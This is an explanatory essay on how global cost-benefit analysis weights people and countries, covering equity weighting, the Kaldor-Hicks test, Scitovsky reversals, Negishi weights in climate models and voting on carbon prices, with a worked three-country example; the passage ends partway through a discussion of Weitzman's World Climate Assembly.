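# Weighting People and Countries in Global Cost-Benefit Analysis

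## Four ways to add up what people would pay to avoid a shared harm

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's gains with its costs, both expressed in money. Governments use it for roads, dams, safety rules and limits on pollution. Global cost-benefit analysis applies the method to problems that affect every country. Incomes differ enormously across the world, so people would pay very different sums to avoid the same harm. A single country can partly ignore this difficulty, but it is hard to avoid globally. An analyst who wants one worldwide figure has to decide how much each person's sum counts.

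The problem arises with global public harms, which affect people in all countries and whose reduction benefits everyone, whether or not they pay. Climate change is the standard case. Kaufman (2022), in *How the Unequal Effects of Climate Change Broke Economists’ Favorite Tool*, stresses that carbon dioxide disperses across the planet and stays in the air for centuries, so the people who gain when one country cuts its emissions mostly live elsewhere, and many are not yet born. Similarly, a country that contains a new virus at its source also protects people who contributed nothing to the effort.

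Economists measure how much a harm matters to someone by willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person would give up to avoid a harm or obtain a benefit. A related measure, willingness to accept, is the least compensation the person would take to put up with the harm. The two can differ widely because income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for.

Kaufman breaks the textbook procedure into four steps. The analyst decides whose gains and losses count, estimates what the policy is worth in money to each of those people, adds the estimates, and gives policymakers the total. Kaufman calls the adding highly controversial. The main reason is diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being as their income grows. In Kaufman's example, $100 matters a great deal to a poor person and hardly at all to Elon Musk. *Equity Weighting*,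 a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, cites an estimate that a dollar does thirteen times as much good for a poor person as for a rich one.

Analysts have four main ways to add up what people would pay to avoid a shared harm. Market-dollar weighting ("one dollar, one vote") counts every dollar equally, whoever holds it. Population weighting weights each country's average by its number of people. Country averaging ("one country, one vote") gives each country's average the same weight, whatever its population. Equity weighting multiplies each person's gains and losses by an equity weight, which rises as income falls because a dollar matters more to a poorer person.

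*Distribution and cost-benefit analysis*, a manual chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a project that brings person R a gain of €200 and person P a loss of €100. The net benefit is a × 200 − b × 100, where a and b are the weights on R and P. Conventional analysis leaves the weights out, which is itself a choice to set both at one, and finds a gain of €100. If P is so much poorer than R that b is more than twice a, the same project produces a net loss.

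### Why valuations of a shared good add up

For an ordinary good such as bread, everyone faces the same price and buys a different amount, and total demand is the sum of those amounts. Everyone gets the same amount of a public good but values it differently, so we add their valuations instead. In *Allocation and Distribution*, Bergstrom (2002) describes this as adding demand curves vertically rather than horizontally, as for private goods, and credits the diagram to Howard Bowen in 1943 and a similar one to the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl well before that.

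Economists now cite Paul Samuelson's version, from a 1954 paper (Pickhardt 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*). He defines a public good as one "which all enjoy in common" (quoted in *Private Good, Externality, Public Good*), meaning that one person's use of it takes nothing away from another's. Samuelson's rule is to provide such a good up to the point where people's marginal valuations add up to its marginal cost. Suppose three neighbours would pay $5, $3 and $1 for one more unit of clean air, and the unit costs $7. None of them would buy it alone, but together they value it at $9, so they can split the bill in a way that leaves all three better off. Further units are worth less to each of them and usually cost more to supply, so the neighbours should stop when the sum of their valuations has fallen to the cost of the next unit.

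In *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, Bergstrom (1993) calls this the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes that pay for the good do not distort people's behavior.

Climate economists apply the same idea with the social cost of carbon (SCC), the money value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon or carbon dioxide. It is the sum in Samuelson's rule, taken over everyone the extra tonne harms. Because a tonne emitted today does damage for a long time, economists also add up the damage across future years, using a discount rate to shrink later damage. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) describes the SCC as a yardstick for how intense climate policy should be. Under Samuelson's rule, cutting emissions is worthwhile as long as avoiding another tonne costs less than the SCC.

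A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a price per tonne of carbon is 3.67 times the equivalent price per tonne of carbon dioxide. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives the same estimate as $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide and $310 per tonne of carbon.

Samuelson's rule identifies efficient outcomes, meaning those from which nobody could gain without someone else losing. There are usually many of them, because the valuations that go into the sum depend on who has the money. Bergstrom's lecture considers a household of two, Claude and Dorothy, in which Claude is keener on the public good. The household has resources W to divide between the public good and each person's private spending. The efficient amount of the public good is W/2 plus half of Claude's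 private spending. The amount that satisfies the rule is therefore three-fifths of W if the two have equal private spending, close to half of W if nearly all the private spending goes to Dorothy, and close to two-thirds of W if nearly all of it goes to Claude.

Bergstrom and Cornes identified an exception, a family of preferences for which the efficient amount of the public good is the same however income is divided. This family includes the case where everyone has the same tastes and would give up the same fraction of their private spending for a little more of the public good. When those fractions differ from person to person, the plain sum of dollars generally depends on the existing distribution of income.

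Many regional climate models maximise a weighted sum of well-being across regions. They use Negishi weights, which are higher for richer regions, so that the model recommends no transfers between regions. Lang (2026) shows in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* that the carbon price in such a model equals Samuelson's sum, which is the marginal benefits of cutting emissions, in money, added over all regions. Adding up dollars without weights therefore implicitly counts a rich person's well-being for more, by just enough to cancel the lower value of a dollar to that person.

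### One harm, three countries

We can compare the four schemes using a small example with hypothetical figures. Three countries face one shared harm, and everyone within a country is alike. To avoid the harm, poorer people would give up a larger share of their income but a smaller sum of money. This pattern fits the conclusion of *How Much Damage Will Climate Change Do?* (Tol, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2000) that poorer countries are more vulnerable to climate change.

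| | Country A | Country B | Country C | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (millions) | 100 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Income per head | $60,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $14,800 |
| Total income (billions) | $6,000 | $15,000 | $1,200 | $22,200 |
| WTP as share of income | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | |
| WTP per head | $600 | $225 | $60 | $206 |
| Total WTP (billions) | $60 | $225 | $24 | $309 |

Market-dollar weighting adds up the last row, which values the harm at $309 billion. Country A has 7% of the people but accounts for 19% of that total, while Country C has 27% of the people and accounts for 8%.

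Country averaging can start from the share of income that people in each country would pay. The average of 1%, 1.5% and 2% is 1.5%, and 1.5% of world income is $333 billion. This method counts the 100 million people of A as much as the billion people of B.

If the analyst instead averages the shares over people, the 400 million who would give up 2% raise the figure more than the 100 million who would give up 1% lower it. The average is 1.6%, or $355 billion of world income, 15% more than the plain sum. People's tastes and losses are the same in all three totals.

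### What "population weighting" averages

Counting people instead of dollars only partly explains the $355 billion, as the following algebra shows. Let nᵢ be the number of people in country i, yᵢ their income per head and vᵢ their WTP per head in dollars. World population is N, world income is Y, and average world income is ȳ = Y/N.

Suppose the analyst weights average WTP in dollars by population. That gives an average per person for the world, and multiplying by the number of people gives a world total:

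N × (Σ nᵢvᵢ / N) = Σ nᵢvᵢ

The N's cancel, leaving the plain dollar sum. In the example, the population-weighted average of $600, $225 and $60 is $206, and multiplying that by 1,500 million people gives $309 billion. Population weighting of dollars is the same as market-dollar weighting, because a country's total is already its average multiplied by its population.

Now let the analyst weight shares of income by population, where the share is vᵢ/yᵢ, and apply the average to world income:

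Y × (Σ nᵢ(vᵢ/yᵢ) / N) = Σ nᵢvᵢ × (ȳ/yᵢ)

The right side multiplies each country's dollars by ȳ/yᵢ, which is called an equity weight. The general formula is (ȳ/yᵢ) raised to the power η, where η, inequality aversion, sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. At η = 1, doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar, and the weight is simply ȳ/yᵢ. The weight equals one at the reference income, which here is the world average. A different reference would rescale the total and the weighted cost of any project by the same factor.

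So a population average of income shares is the same as equity weighting with η = 1 and world average income as the reference. In the example, a dollar in A gets a weight of 0.247, a dollar in B 0.987 and a dollar in C 4.93. The three countries' totals of $60, $225 and $24 billion become $14.8, $222 and $118.4 billion, which add to $355 billion. Country C now accounts for a third of the total.

If doubling income halves the value of a dollar (η = 1), then losing 1% of income reduces a rich person's and a poor person's well-being by the same amount, so averaging percentage losses over people also averages their losses of well-being. This equivalence is exact for individuals. When the analyst has only national averages, as in most climate studies, it holds for the average person in each country, and the calculation leaves out differences between rich and poor within countries. An analyst who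 thinks η is 1.5 or 2 should give more weight to poorer people's percentage losses, and one who thinks a dollar is worth the same to everyone should add up dollars instead.

The $355 billion can also be read through Bergstrom's point about the distribution of income. If every person in the example had the world average income of $14,800 and still gave up the same share of it, the plain dollar sum would be $355 billion. But the shares might change with income. People in C may be willing to give up 2% partly because poverty leaves them exposed, in which case they would presumably give up a smaller share if they were richer.

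Both population weighting and country averaging are therefore ambiguous until the analyst names the quantity averaged. The example above averaged the three countries' WTP as shares. Averaging it in dollars instead gives $295 a head, or $442.5 billion for the world. A's $600 then gets a third of the weight, although only one person in fifteen lives in A.

Published climate figures show the same ambiguity. *Distribution of Total Impacts*, part of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, reports an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that 2.5°C of warming would cause a loss of 1.5% of world income if regions are weighted by output, or 1.9% if they are weighted by population. Weighting each region's percentage loss by its output gives the total dollar loss as a share of world income. Weighting dollar losses per person by population would also give 1.5%, by the first identity, so the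 1.9% must be a population-weighted average of losses as shares of income. That makes it an equity-weighted figure with η = 1, although it is not labelled as one. In 2007 the IPCC called this method "population-based equity weighting" and contrasted it with Tol's "utility-based" weighting. The contrast suggests two different principles, but the population-based method already includes an assumption about utility.

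Tol's estimates for 1°C of warming, in the same 2001 table, change sign with the method. The output-weighted total is a gain of 2.3% of world income. Valuing the impacts at world average prices gives a loss of 2.7%, and equity weighting gives a gain of 0.2%. Tol estimates gains in rich regions (3.4% of income in North America and 3.7% in the rich countries of Europe) and a loss of 4.1% in Africa. The uncertainty is large. The equity-weighted figure has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the IPCC had very low confidence in all the individual numbers, which are also a quarter of a century old. They still show that when some countries gain and others lose, the weights can determine whether the world total is a benefit or a harm. In the three-country example every country loses, so the weights change only the size of the total.

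A cruder method is to count how many people are worse off. The IPCC's *Aggregate Impacts*, also from 2001, compared the populations of the regions that lose with those of the regions that gain. It suggested that a majority of people might already be worse off at 1–2°C of warming even if the money total were positive, because rich economies produce most of the world's output with a small part of its population. The IPCC called this calculation back-of-the-envelope. Unlike a weighted total, it treats someone who loses 0.1% of their income the same as someone who loses 10%.

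### A project at $320 billion and at $340 billion

Suppose a project would remove the harm entirely and everyone pays for it in proportion to income. This financing rule is the simplest to analyse because a cost that takes the same percentage from everyone has the same total whether the analyst adds dollars, averages income shares over countries or averages them over people. The analyst can then compare the three WTP totals directly with the project's cost. Sharing the cost differently would change the results. With an equal charge per head, for instance, the people of C would pay several times what the project is worth to them.

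| Per person | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTP | $600 | $225 | $60 |
| Charge if the project costs $320 billion | $865 | $216 | $43 |
| Charge if the project costs $340 billion | $919 | $230 | $46 |

If the project costs $320 billion, the charge is 1.44% of income. People in B gain about $9 each, people in C gain about $17 each, and people in A lose about $265 each. A majority of countries and 1,400 million of the 1,500 million people are in favour. The project is worth its price by the country average of shares ($333 billion) and the population average of shares ($355 billion), but not by the plain dollar sum ($309 billion).

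The people of A lose $26.5 billion in total, and the people of B and C gain $15.5 billion. Those who gain could not fully compensate those who lose, even if they handed over every dollar of their gains. A defender of the dollar sum would point to this shortfall. The reply is that the $265 is less than half a percent of income for someone in A, while the $17 is more than half a percent for someone in C.

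At $340 billion, the charge rises to 1.53% of income. People in B now lose about $5 each, while those in C still gain $14 each. Two of the three countries, with 1,100 million people between them, are against the project. Of the three totals, only the $355 billion one still exceeds the cost. A plain population average of percentages therefore supports a project that most of the population would vote against. This happens because the average, unlike a vote, reflects how much each person gains or loses. The billion people in B would lose only 0.03% of their income, whereas the 400 million in C would gain nearly 0.5% of theirs.

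Anyone who weights the benefits has to weight the costs in the same way, a point Legal Planet also makes about equity weights. The $442.5 billion from averaging dollars by country looks like the strongest case for the project only if the charges are not averaged the same way. When they are, A's large charge counts for a third of the average, the cost rises from $320 billion to $562 billion, and the project fails by a wide margin.

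### Adding up opinions about policy

The dollar figures and income shares in the example describe how large a harm is to somebody, while a vote or a preferred carbon price is an opinion about what everyone should do. That opinion depends on what the policy costs the voter as well as on the harm.

With the cost in proportion to income, each country has a break-even project, the most expensive one that its people would back. For A it is 1% of world income, or $222 billion; for B it is $333 billion and for C $444 billion. An analyst can average these opinions. The average is $309 billion when weighted by each country's income, $333 billion when countries count equally, and $355 billion when weighted by population. These averages exactly match the three totals for harm. In a majority vote, countries withdraw their support one by one as the cost rises, and the outcome depends on the median voter,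 who lives in B. Both majorities therefore back projects only up to $333 billion, which is why they approved the project at $320 billion and rejected it at $340 billion. This limit matches the simple country average only because the shares are evenly spaced.

Lang proves a similar result for carbon prices. A country's preferred uniform price is the single worldwide carbon price it would choose for its own benefit if every country had to apply it. Lang assumes that each extra tonne does the same damage as the last, and that the emissions a country can cut before costs climb are proportional to the size of its economy. The carbon price under Negishi weights is then the income-weighted average of countries' preferred prices ("one dollar, one vote"). If η = 1 as well and the policy barely changes relative incomes, the price that maximises the unweighted sum of everyone's well-being is approximately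 the population-weighted average of preferred prices ("one person, one vote").

Lang acknowledges that this link between harms and opinions depends on the assumptions. In general, a country's preferred price rises with its own damages and with the share of emission cuts that other countries would have to make. Two countries that suffer equally from climate change can therefore prefer different prices if one can cut emissions more easily. Lang's population average is a mean, while Martin Weitzman, who introduced the idea of preferred uniform prices, used "one person, one vote" to describe majority voting, which selects the median.

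The gap between mean and median can be large. Dong and colleagues used survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate how impatient each person is and how fast each thinks the value of extra income falls as income rises. They then calculated the SCC implied by each person's views. They used the same model of the world economy and the same worldwide damages for every respondent, so the results differ only because people's attitudes differ. The mean, which they describe as direct democracy on a global scale, is $31 per tonne of carbon. The median is $7, and more than three-quarters of the respondents have a figure below the mean. A majority vote among them would produce a figure much nearer to $7.

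The result also depends on whether the analyst averages people's attitudes before calculating the SCC or averages their individual SCCs afterwards. Dong and colleagues find that the average of the individual SCCs is 5.6 times the SCC calculated from average attitudes. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024), which uses the views of 76 countries, also finds that the average of the countries' SCCs is higher than the SCC for average preferences, in all six ways of calibrating those preferences. In these calculations the SCC cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few very patient people or countries raise the average, and no one else's SCC can be low enough to offset theirs.

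Dong and colleagues then apply the other weightings to the country averages. The result is $34 per tonne of carbon under one country, one vote; $43 under one dollar, one vote; and $55 under equity weights. These numbers don't test the four schemes for adding up harms, although the labels match. Counting dollars lowers the total in the three-country example because the rich would give up a smaller share of their income, but it raises the result in the survey because people in rich countries such as the Netherlands and Sweden have attitudes that imply a higher SCC.

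The equity-weighted $55 is the hardest of these to interpret. An equity weight converts money that a person would gain or lose into well-being, but a respondent's SCC is a judgment about damage to the whole world. Someone in Ghana whose answers imply a high SCC does not lose more than a neighbour whose answers imply a low one, so the argument that a dollar is worth more to the poor does not justify multiplying the Ghanaian figure. Giving poorer people more say over climate policy would need a different justification, such as their greater stake in the outcome.

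## Counting every dollar equally

The usual result of a cost-benefit analysis is the plain dollar sum, which came to $309 billion in the three-country example. Its justification goes back to 1939, when the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a way to judge reforms that help some people and hurt others. A reform counts as an improvement if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if nobody pays any compensation. Economists call this the Kaldor-Hicks test or the potential Pareto improvement test. A Pareto improvement makes some people better off and nobody worse off, and payments from gainers to losers could turn any reform that passes the test into one.

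Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Repeal harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor thought it enough for an economist to show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landowners and still gain. He considered whether to pay them a political question. Hicks did not insist on payment either, but wanted reformers to be more explicit about which tax changes would be suitable compensation.

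Analysts apply the test by adding up dollars. Suppose the project in the three-country example costs $300 billion, again shared in proportion to income, so everyone pays 1.35% of theirs. People in A each pay $811 for something worth $600 to them, and together they lose $21.1 billion. People in B gain $22.3 billion and people in C gain $7.8 billion. The gainers could cover A's loss and keep $9 billion, which is the $309 billion sum minus the cost.

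### The case for the plain sum

Nineteenth-century utilitarians were willing to add one person's satisfaction to another's. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that no one can observe or measure whether a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and most economists came to agree. But almost every policy has losers, so economists who accepted his argument had no way to recommend anything. The Kaldor-Hicks test gave them a way to do so, because people's choices reveal what they would pay, and a dollar is the same unit for everyone. An analyst who weights dollars by well-being must first decide how much more a dollar does for the poor. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe 2012) holds that no objective criterion can rank one distribution of income above another.

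The plain sum is also consistent with the trade-offs that people make for themselves. A person in C would pay at most $60 to avoid the harm, preferring to spend the rest of a small income on other things. Equity weighting with η = 1 multiplies that $60 by 4.93, so an analyst could justify spending $296 of an average earner's money to spare this person the harm, although the person might well prefer $100 in cash. The argument weakens if the person's willingness to accept is far higher than $60.

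Supporters of the plain sum can still care about the poor. A commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, explains that many economists think benefits and costs should count the same whoever receives them, and that their distribution is an important but separate question. On this view the analyst reports how large the gains and losses are, and elected politicians decide who should have more.

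Counting all dollars equally is also more inclusive than much government practice. American regulators have traditionally counted only effects on Americans, which gives foreigners a weight of zero. The commentary cites an estimate that the United States bears only 7–23% of the worldwide social cost of carbon, so a domestic analysis leaves out most of the harm. It adds that an analyst who takes the global view must do so throughout, even where that lowers the benefits, such as in valuing lives at what the whole world would pay to save them.

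The remaining argument concerns many decisions taken together. Suppose each of a hundred projects is equally likely to bring a person a $3 gain or a $2 loss. On average the person ends up $50 ahead, with less than a 2% chance of ending up behind. A government that approved only projects that help everyone would have rejected all hundred. So a society that consistently chooses projects by their net dollar gain should grow richer, and most of its members should share in the gain even without compensation.

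This depends on gains and losses falling roughly at random. That is plausible for roads and safety rules within one country. It is much less plausible for climate change, where a country's location and poverty determine its losses and the same countries lose year after year. Counting every dollar equally also favors richer people, because they are willing to pay more, so projects that suit them pass more easily.

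### Compensation that nobody pays

A project that gives $100 to each person in A and costs each person in C $22.50 produces gains of $10 billion and losses of $9 billion, so it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. But people in A gain 0.17% of their income, while four times as many people in C lose 0.75% of theirs. With η = 1, the loss of well-being is about eighteen times the gain.

The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010), argued that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing." If the gainers do pay the losers, everyone is better off and no test is needed. If they do not, it is hard to see why society is better off just because they could have paid.

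Defenders reply that a rule requiring actual payment would give every loser a veto. Britain would have had to keep the Corn Laws until it had compensated every landowner. They can also argue that the plain sum shows when a project is a wasteful way to help people. When the project in the three-country example cost $320 billion, people in A lost $26.5 billion so that people in B and C could gain $15.5 billion. If A is prepared to lose that much, it could instead drop the project and give B and C $20 billion, leaving all three countries better off than the project would. This is a strong argument against using weights to justify the project, but only if A would really send the money, and rich countries have never made transfers on anything like the scale required.

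The deeper difficulty is that willingness to pay depends on how much money people have as well as how much they care, and the plain sum cannot separate the two. A person in A would pay ten times as much as a person in C to avoid the same harm, although the person in C would give up twice the share of income. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1956 that the founders of modern welfare economics thought market dollars would deserve equal ethical weight only after a redistribution of wealth.

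Defenders of counting every dollar equally can accept all this and say that the sum measures resources, not need. But this weakens their claim that adding dollars requires no judgment about whose welfare matters more. An analyst can measure what each person would pay without comparing people. To recommend a project that helps A and hurts C, though, they must treat a dollar gained by A as making up for a dollar lost by C. Stanton describes this as interpersonal comparison returning "through the back door".

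### Changes that pass in both directions

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem with the Kaldor-Hicks test. A change can pass, and then reversing the change can pass too. Just and colleagues explain this with an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in which a project alters how much wheat and cotton two people have. Both people would rather have one unit of each good than two units of either.

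| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. 1 | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Ms. 2 | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

After the project, Ms. 2 could give Mr. 1 a unit of cotton. She would be no worse off than before the project, and he would have one unit of each good, which is better than two units of wheat. The project therefore passes. Undoing the project also passes, because Mr. 1 could then give Ms. 2 a unit of wheat. He would have one unit of wheat, as he did with the project, and she would have one unit of each good, which is better than two units of cotton.

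Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal does not. Samuelson thought this too weak. In 1950 he proposed that people in the new situation must be able to improve on every distribution of well-being they could have reached by redistributing goods in the old one. Few real policies could meet that condition.

Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the practical version of the test, adding up money, has a worse flaw. Analysts often measure a gain by the most money a person could give up after the change, at the new prices, and still be as well off as before. Boadway compared two efficient situations with the same total quantities of goods, so moving between them leaves nothing extra to compensate anyone. Yet the dollar gains exceed the dollar losses in both directions. The apparent surplus arises because each person's gain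 or loss is calculated as if everyone could buy freely at the new prices, although there are not enough of the cheaper goods for that. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later showed that this happens generally when relative prices change and people respond by buying different things.

The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law lists the cases in which the dollar sum is consistent, including a world with a single good, a change that doesn't affect relative prices, people who never switch between goods when prices change, and people with identical tastes who keep buying the same mix of goods as they grow richer. Applied economists usually assume that relative prices don't change. The entry describes going from that assumption to real policy as "a leap of faith".

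Just and colleagues think critics have made too much of Scitovsky's reversals. They prove that when what an economy can produce stays fixed, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. When what it can produce changes, a reversal requires an economy that can make more of some things and less of others than before. Reversals also disappear if the gainers actually compensate the losers, or if the analyst compares only efficient situations. In Coleman's example, an acre can grow one unit of either crop. Before the project, Mr. 1 could have had one unit of wheat and one of cotton instead of two of wheat, without making Ms. 2 worse off, and a sensible government would consider that option too.

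A drawback of their defence is that the test cannot rank two efficient situations. They consider this tolerable because choosing between such situations means choosing between distributions of income. They mention Blackorby and Donaldson's criticism of money measures only in a footnote and do not answer it.

How much this matters for a global harm depends on the size of the change. One extra tonne of carbon dioxide does not move prices, so reversals are of little concern for the plain-sum social cost of carbon. A worldwide programme to replace fossil fuels would change energy prices everywhere, and would give people less of some goods now in return for more secure harvests and coasts later. Reversals can occur in this kind of trade-off. Just and colleagues would answer that governments can adjust the size of such a programme, so they should choose the best point from the whole range of possibilities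 instead of comparing two isolated points.

### Negishi weights in climate models

Many climate economists use models designed to maximise total well-being rather than total dollars, and assume diminishing marginal utility. In a model with rich and poor regions, the biggest available improvement is then to move income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal. Stanton quotes a team of modellers who warned that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". To prevent this, they and others borrowed a method from the economist Takashi Negishi.

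In a competitive market, everyone buys the best bundle of goods they can afford. Negishi proved in 1960 that, under certain conditions, an analyst can find the market outcome by maximising a weighted sum of everyone's well-being. The right weights make each person's bundle cost exactly what that person can pay. To find them, the analyst starts with a guess, lowers the weight of anyone spending too much, raises the weight of anyone spending too little, and repeats until every budget balances.

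The correct weights are inversely proportional to marginal utility, the extra well-being a person gets from one more dollar. At the maximum, moving a dollar between two people cannot raise the weighted total, so weight times marginal utility must be the same for both. If η = 1, marginal utility is one divided by income, so the weight is proportional to income. In the three-country example the weights are 60,000 for a person in A, 15,000 in B and 3,000 in C, so the well-being of someone in A counts twenty times as much as that of someone in C. An extra dollar adds 1/60,000 to well-being in A and 1/3,000 in C, but after weighting it adds one in both. Alan Manne, who helped build the climate model MERGE, interpreted the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights".

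When every dollar counts equally, moving money between regions doesn't raise total welfare, so the model's best policy includes no transfers. Equal weighting also leads to a single carbon price. Suppose the last tonne of emission cuts costs $50 in Japan and $20 in China. Shifting a tonne of cuts from Japan to China saves $30, and it doesn't matter that China pays the $20. Further shifts save money until the last tonne costs the same everywhere.

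Nordhaus and Yang (1996), in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, brought the method into climate policy with RICE, a model that divides the world into ten regions. They first looked for a set of weights, one per region, that would leave no region owing money to others or holding claims on them at the end of the simulation. With those weights, the model produced unrealistically large capital flows between regions, so they capped each region's foreign assets and its current-account deficit at a tenth of its output.

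With the caps, carbon prices were no longer equal across regions. Nordhaus and Yang wanted them equal because they assumed that countries could trade emission permits freely. They therefore set each region's weight in each period to the inverse of its marginal utility at that date. They repeated the calculation until the weights settled, then kept them fixed while comparing climate policies.

The cooperative policy in RICE cuts emissions wherever that costs the fewest dollars. For the year 2000, the efficient cuts were about 17% in China, 7% in Japan and just under 9% in the United States. China's income per head in 1990 was 2% of the American figure. Nordhaus and Yang pointed out that the international climate convention of the time called for rich countries to cut first, the opposite of the efficient pattern. They also found that rich countries might be the main losers from cooperation,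 so a single carbon price need not favour the rich overall. The model has no mechanism for winners to compensate losers.

### What the critics object to

Stanton argues that the weights make these models inconsistent. The models assume that a dollar is worth less to richer people when comparing generations, but not when comparing regions, such as Africa or India with richer parts of the world. If average income grows by 2% a year, people fifty years from now will be 2.7 times as rich as people today. With η = 1, the model counts a dollar of their consumption as 37 cents, before any discount for impatience. Yet it counts a dollar the same for a person in A as for a person in C, who has a twentieth of the income.

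For a modeller who only wants to imitate markets, the discount rate and the regional weights are consistent because both describe how markets behave. Interest rates reflect people's reluctance to give up consumption now for the sake of a richer future, and no market price makes a dollar worth more because a poor person holds it. The inconsistency Stanton identifies is ethical, and it matters once someone uses the model's output to judge what would be best.

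Stanton suggests, among other remedies, that modellers maximise money. That would remove diminishing marginal utility across time as well as across regions, and readers would see what the model was adding up. Stanton would also accept the weights if modellers explained them. Stanton thinks most users of the results do not know that the "optimal" policy gives priority to the welfare of rich countries.

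The time-varying weights also have a technical fault. Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling (2021), in *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates*, show that changing a region's weight over time changes how patient its people are in the model. The weights add γ(ḡ − gᵢ) to a region's rate of impatience, where gᵢ is the region's growth rate, ḡ is a world average growth rate, and γ is the same quantity as η. This makes fast-growing countries artificially patient and slow-growing ones artificially impatient. The abstracts of the 2021 paper and its 2026 journal version state the opposite, but the derivation clearly supports the direction given here.

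The distortion is large. Consumption per head has grown about three percentage points a year faster in India than in the United States since 1980. With γ = 1.5, the weights would make the two countries' rates of impatience differ by 4.5 points. Anthoff and colleagues note that a difference of 1.5 points in the discount rate is enough to explain the disagreement between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how urgently to cut emissions. Patience also determines how much a country saves. According to Lang, Dennig and Emmerling showed that the time-varying weights produce saving rates that do not match the preferences the modeller put in. Negishi's original weights, with one fixed number per person, do not distort saving.

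Anthoff and colleagues also argue, on efficiency grounds alone, that a single carbon price can waste resources when capital cannot move freely between countries. In that case, a poor, fast-growing country has higher interest rates than a rich one. Cutting emissions there today has a high opportunity cost, because the country could earn more by investing the money and cutting emissions later. Its carbon price should therefore start lower and rise faster. They calculate that if the growth gap between India and the United States narrows to one percentage point and the two countries' carbon prices meet in 2070, India's price in 2020 should be less than half the American one. Their model assumes a fixed limit on total emissions, and they leave open whether trading permits would help when capital markets are imperfect.

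### Describing markets and prescribing policy

Nordhaus and Yang wrote that they chose the weights "not as a brief for" the existing distribution of income, but because any improvement has to start from the world as it is. Nordhaus made the point more generally in 2013, in a passage that Lang quotes. Economists can use optimisation to simulate competitive markets or to compare how good different policies are. Climate economists call the first use positive and the second normative. If the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, Nordhaus wrote, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties".

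This answers the charge that Nordhaus thinks the well-being of the rich matters more. The weights are used to find a market outcome, and someone can calculate that outcome without endorsing it. It is harder to see how the defence applies to the carbon price, which is the price that would make the world economy efficient given who owns what today. It is not a forecast, because markets without climate policy set no carbon price, and Nordhaus and Yang described the cooperative policy as unrealistic. Anyone who recommends that price to governments is prescribing policy rather than describing markets, and needs a separate reason to base the policy on today's distribution of wealth.

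The most common reason for counting every dollar equally is that large transfers between countries are politically impossible. Stanton grants that the weighted result would be optimal if income could not be redistributed. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2016), a short comment on Stanton's article, disagrees. It argues that even if no one can redistribute income, a government that cares equally about everyone would still choose the climate policy that does the most for people's well-being, and would have no reason to multiply each person's well-being by their wealth.

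Lang's treatment supports the comment. An analyst can choose welfare weights on ethical grounds and then rule out transfers as a separate constraint, just as they rule out technologies that do not exist. When transfers are impossible, the policy that maximises dollars is only one of many Pareto-efficient policies. Choosing it over the others requires an argument about fairness, such as the claim that gains and losses will even out over many decisions.

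## Counting every person equally

An analyst who wants people to count equally regardless of what they can afford could give each person one vote. "One person, one vote" has three meanings in this debate, which can lead to different policies.

Suppose three people would like carbon prices of $10, $20 and $90. Under majority rule they would settle on $20, the median, because two of the three would prefer it to any lower price and two would prefer it to any higher one. The average of their preferred prices is $40. Giving equal weight to each person's welfare means choosing the price that produces the most total well-being. Finding that price requires knowing how much each person loses as the price moves away from the one they want, as well as which price they want.

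If the third person learns that rising seas threaten their home, and wants $300 instead of $90, the majority still chooses $20, because a vote depends only on which side of a proposal each person is on. The average rises to $110, because it also depends on how far people want to move the price. That distance is only a rough sign of how strongly people feel. Someone who wants $90 may hardly mind getting $20, while someone who wants $10 may lose their job if the price is $40. An analyst who adds up welfare counts such losses directly, but has to compare one person's loss with another's.

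### A vote on one carbon price

Weitzman (2017), in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, worked out what majority rule would mean for climate policy. When countries negotiate separate limits on their emissions, each has a reason to ask for a generous limit and leave the effort to others. Weitzman instead imagined a World Climate Assembly that votes on a single minimum carbon price for every country. Each country has votes in proportion to its population and casts them as its citizens would wish. Its government can reach the minimum price through a tax, tradable permits or a mixture, and it keeps the revenue. Because that money goes back to its own residents, a higher price costs the country only the expense of cutting emissions.

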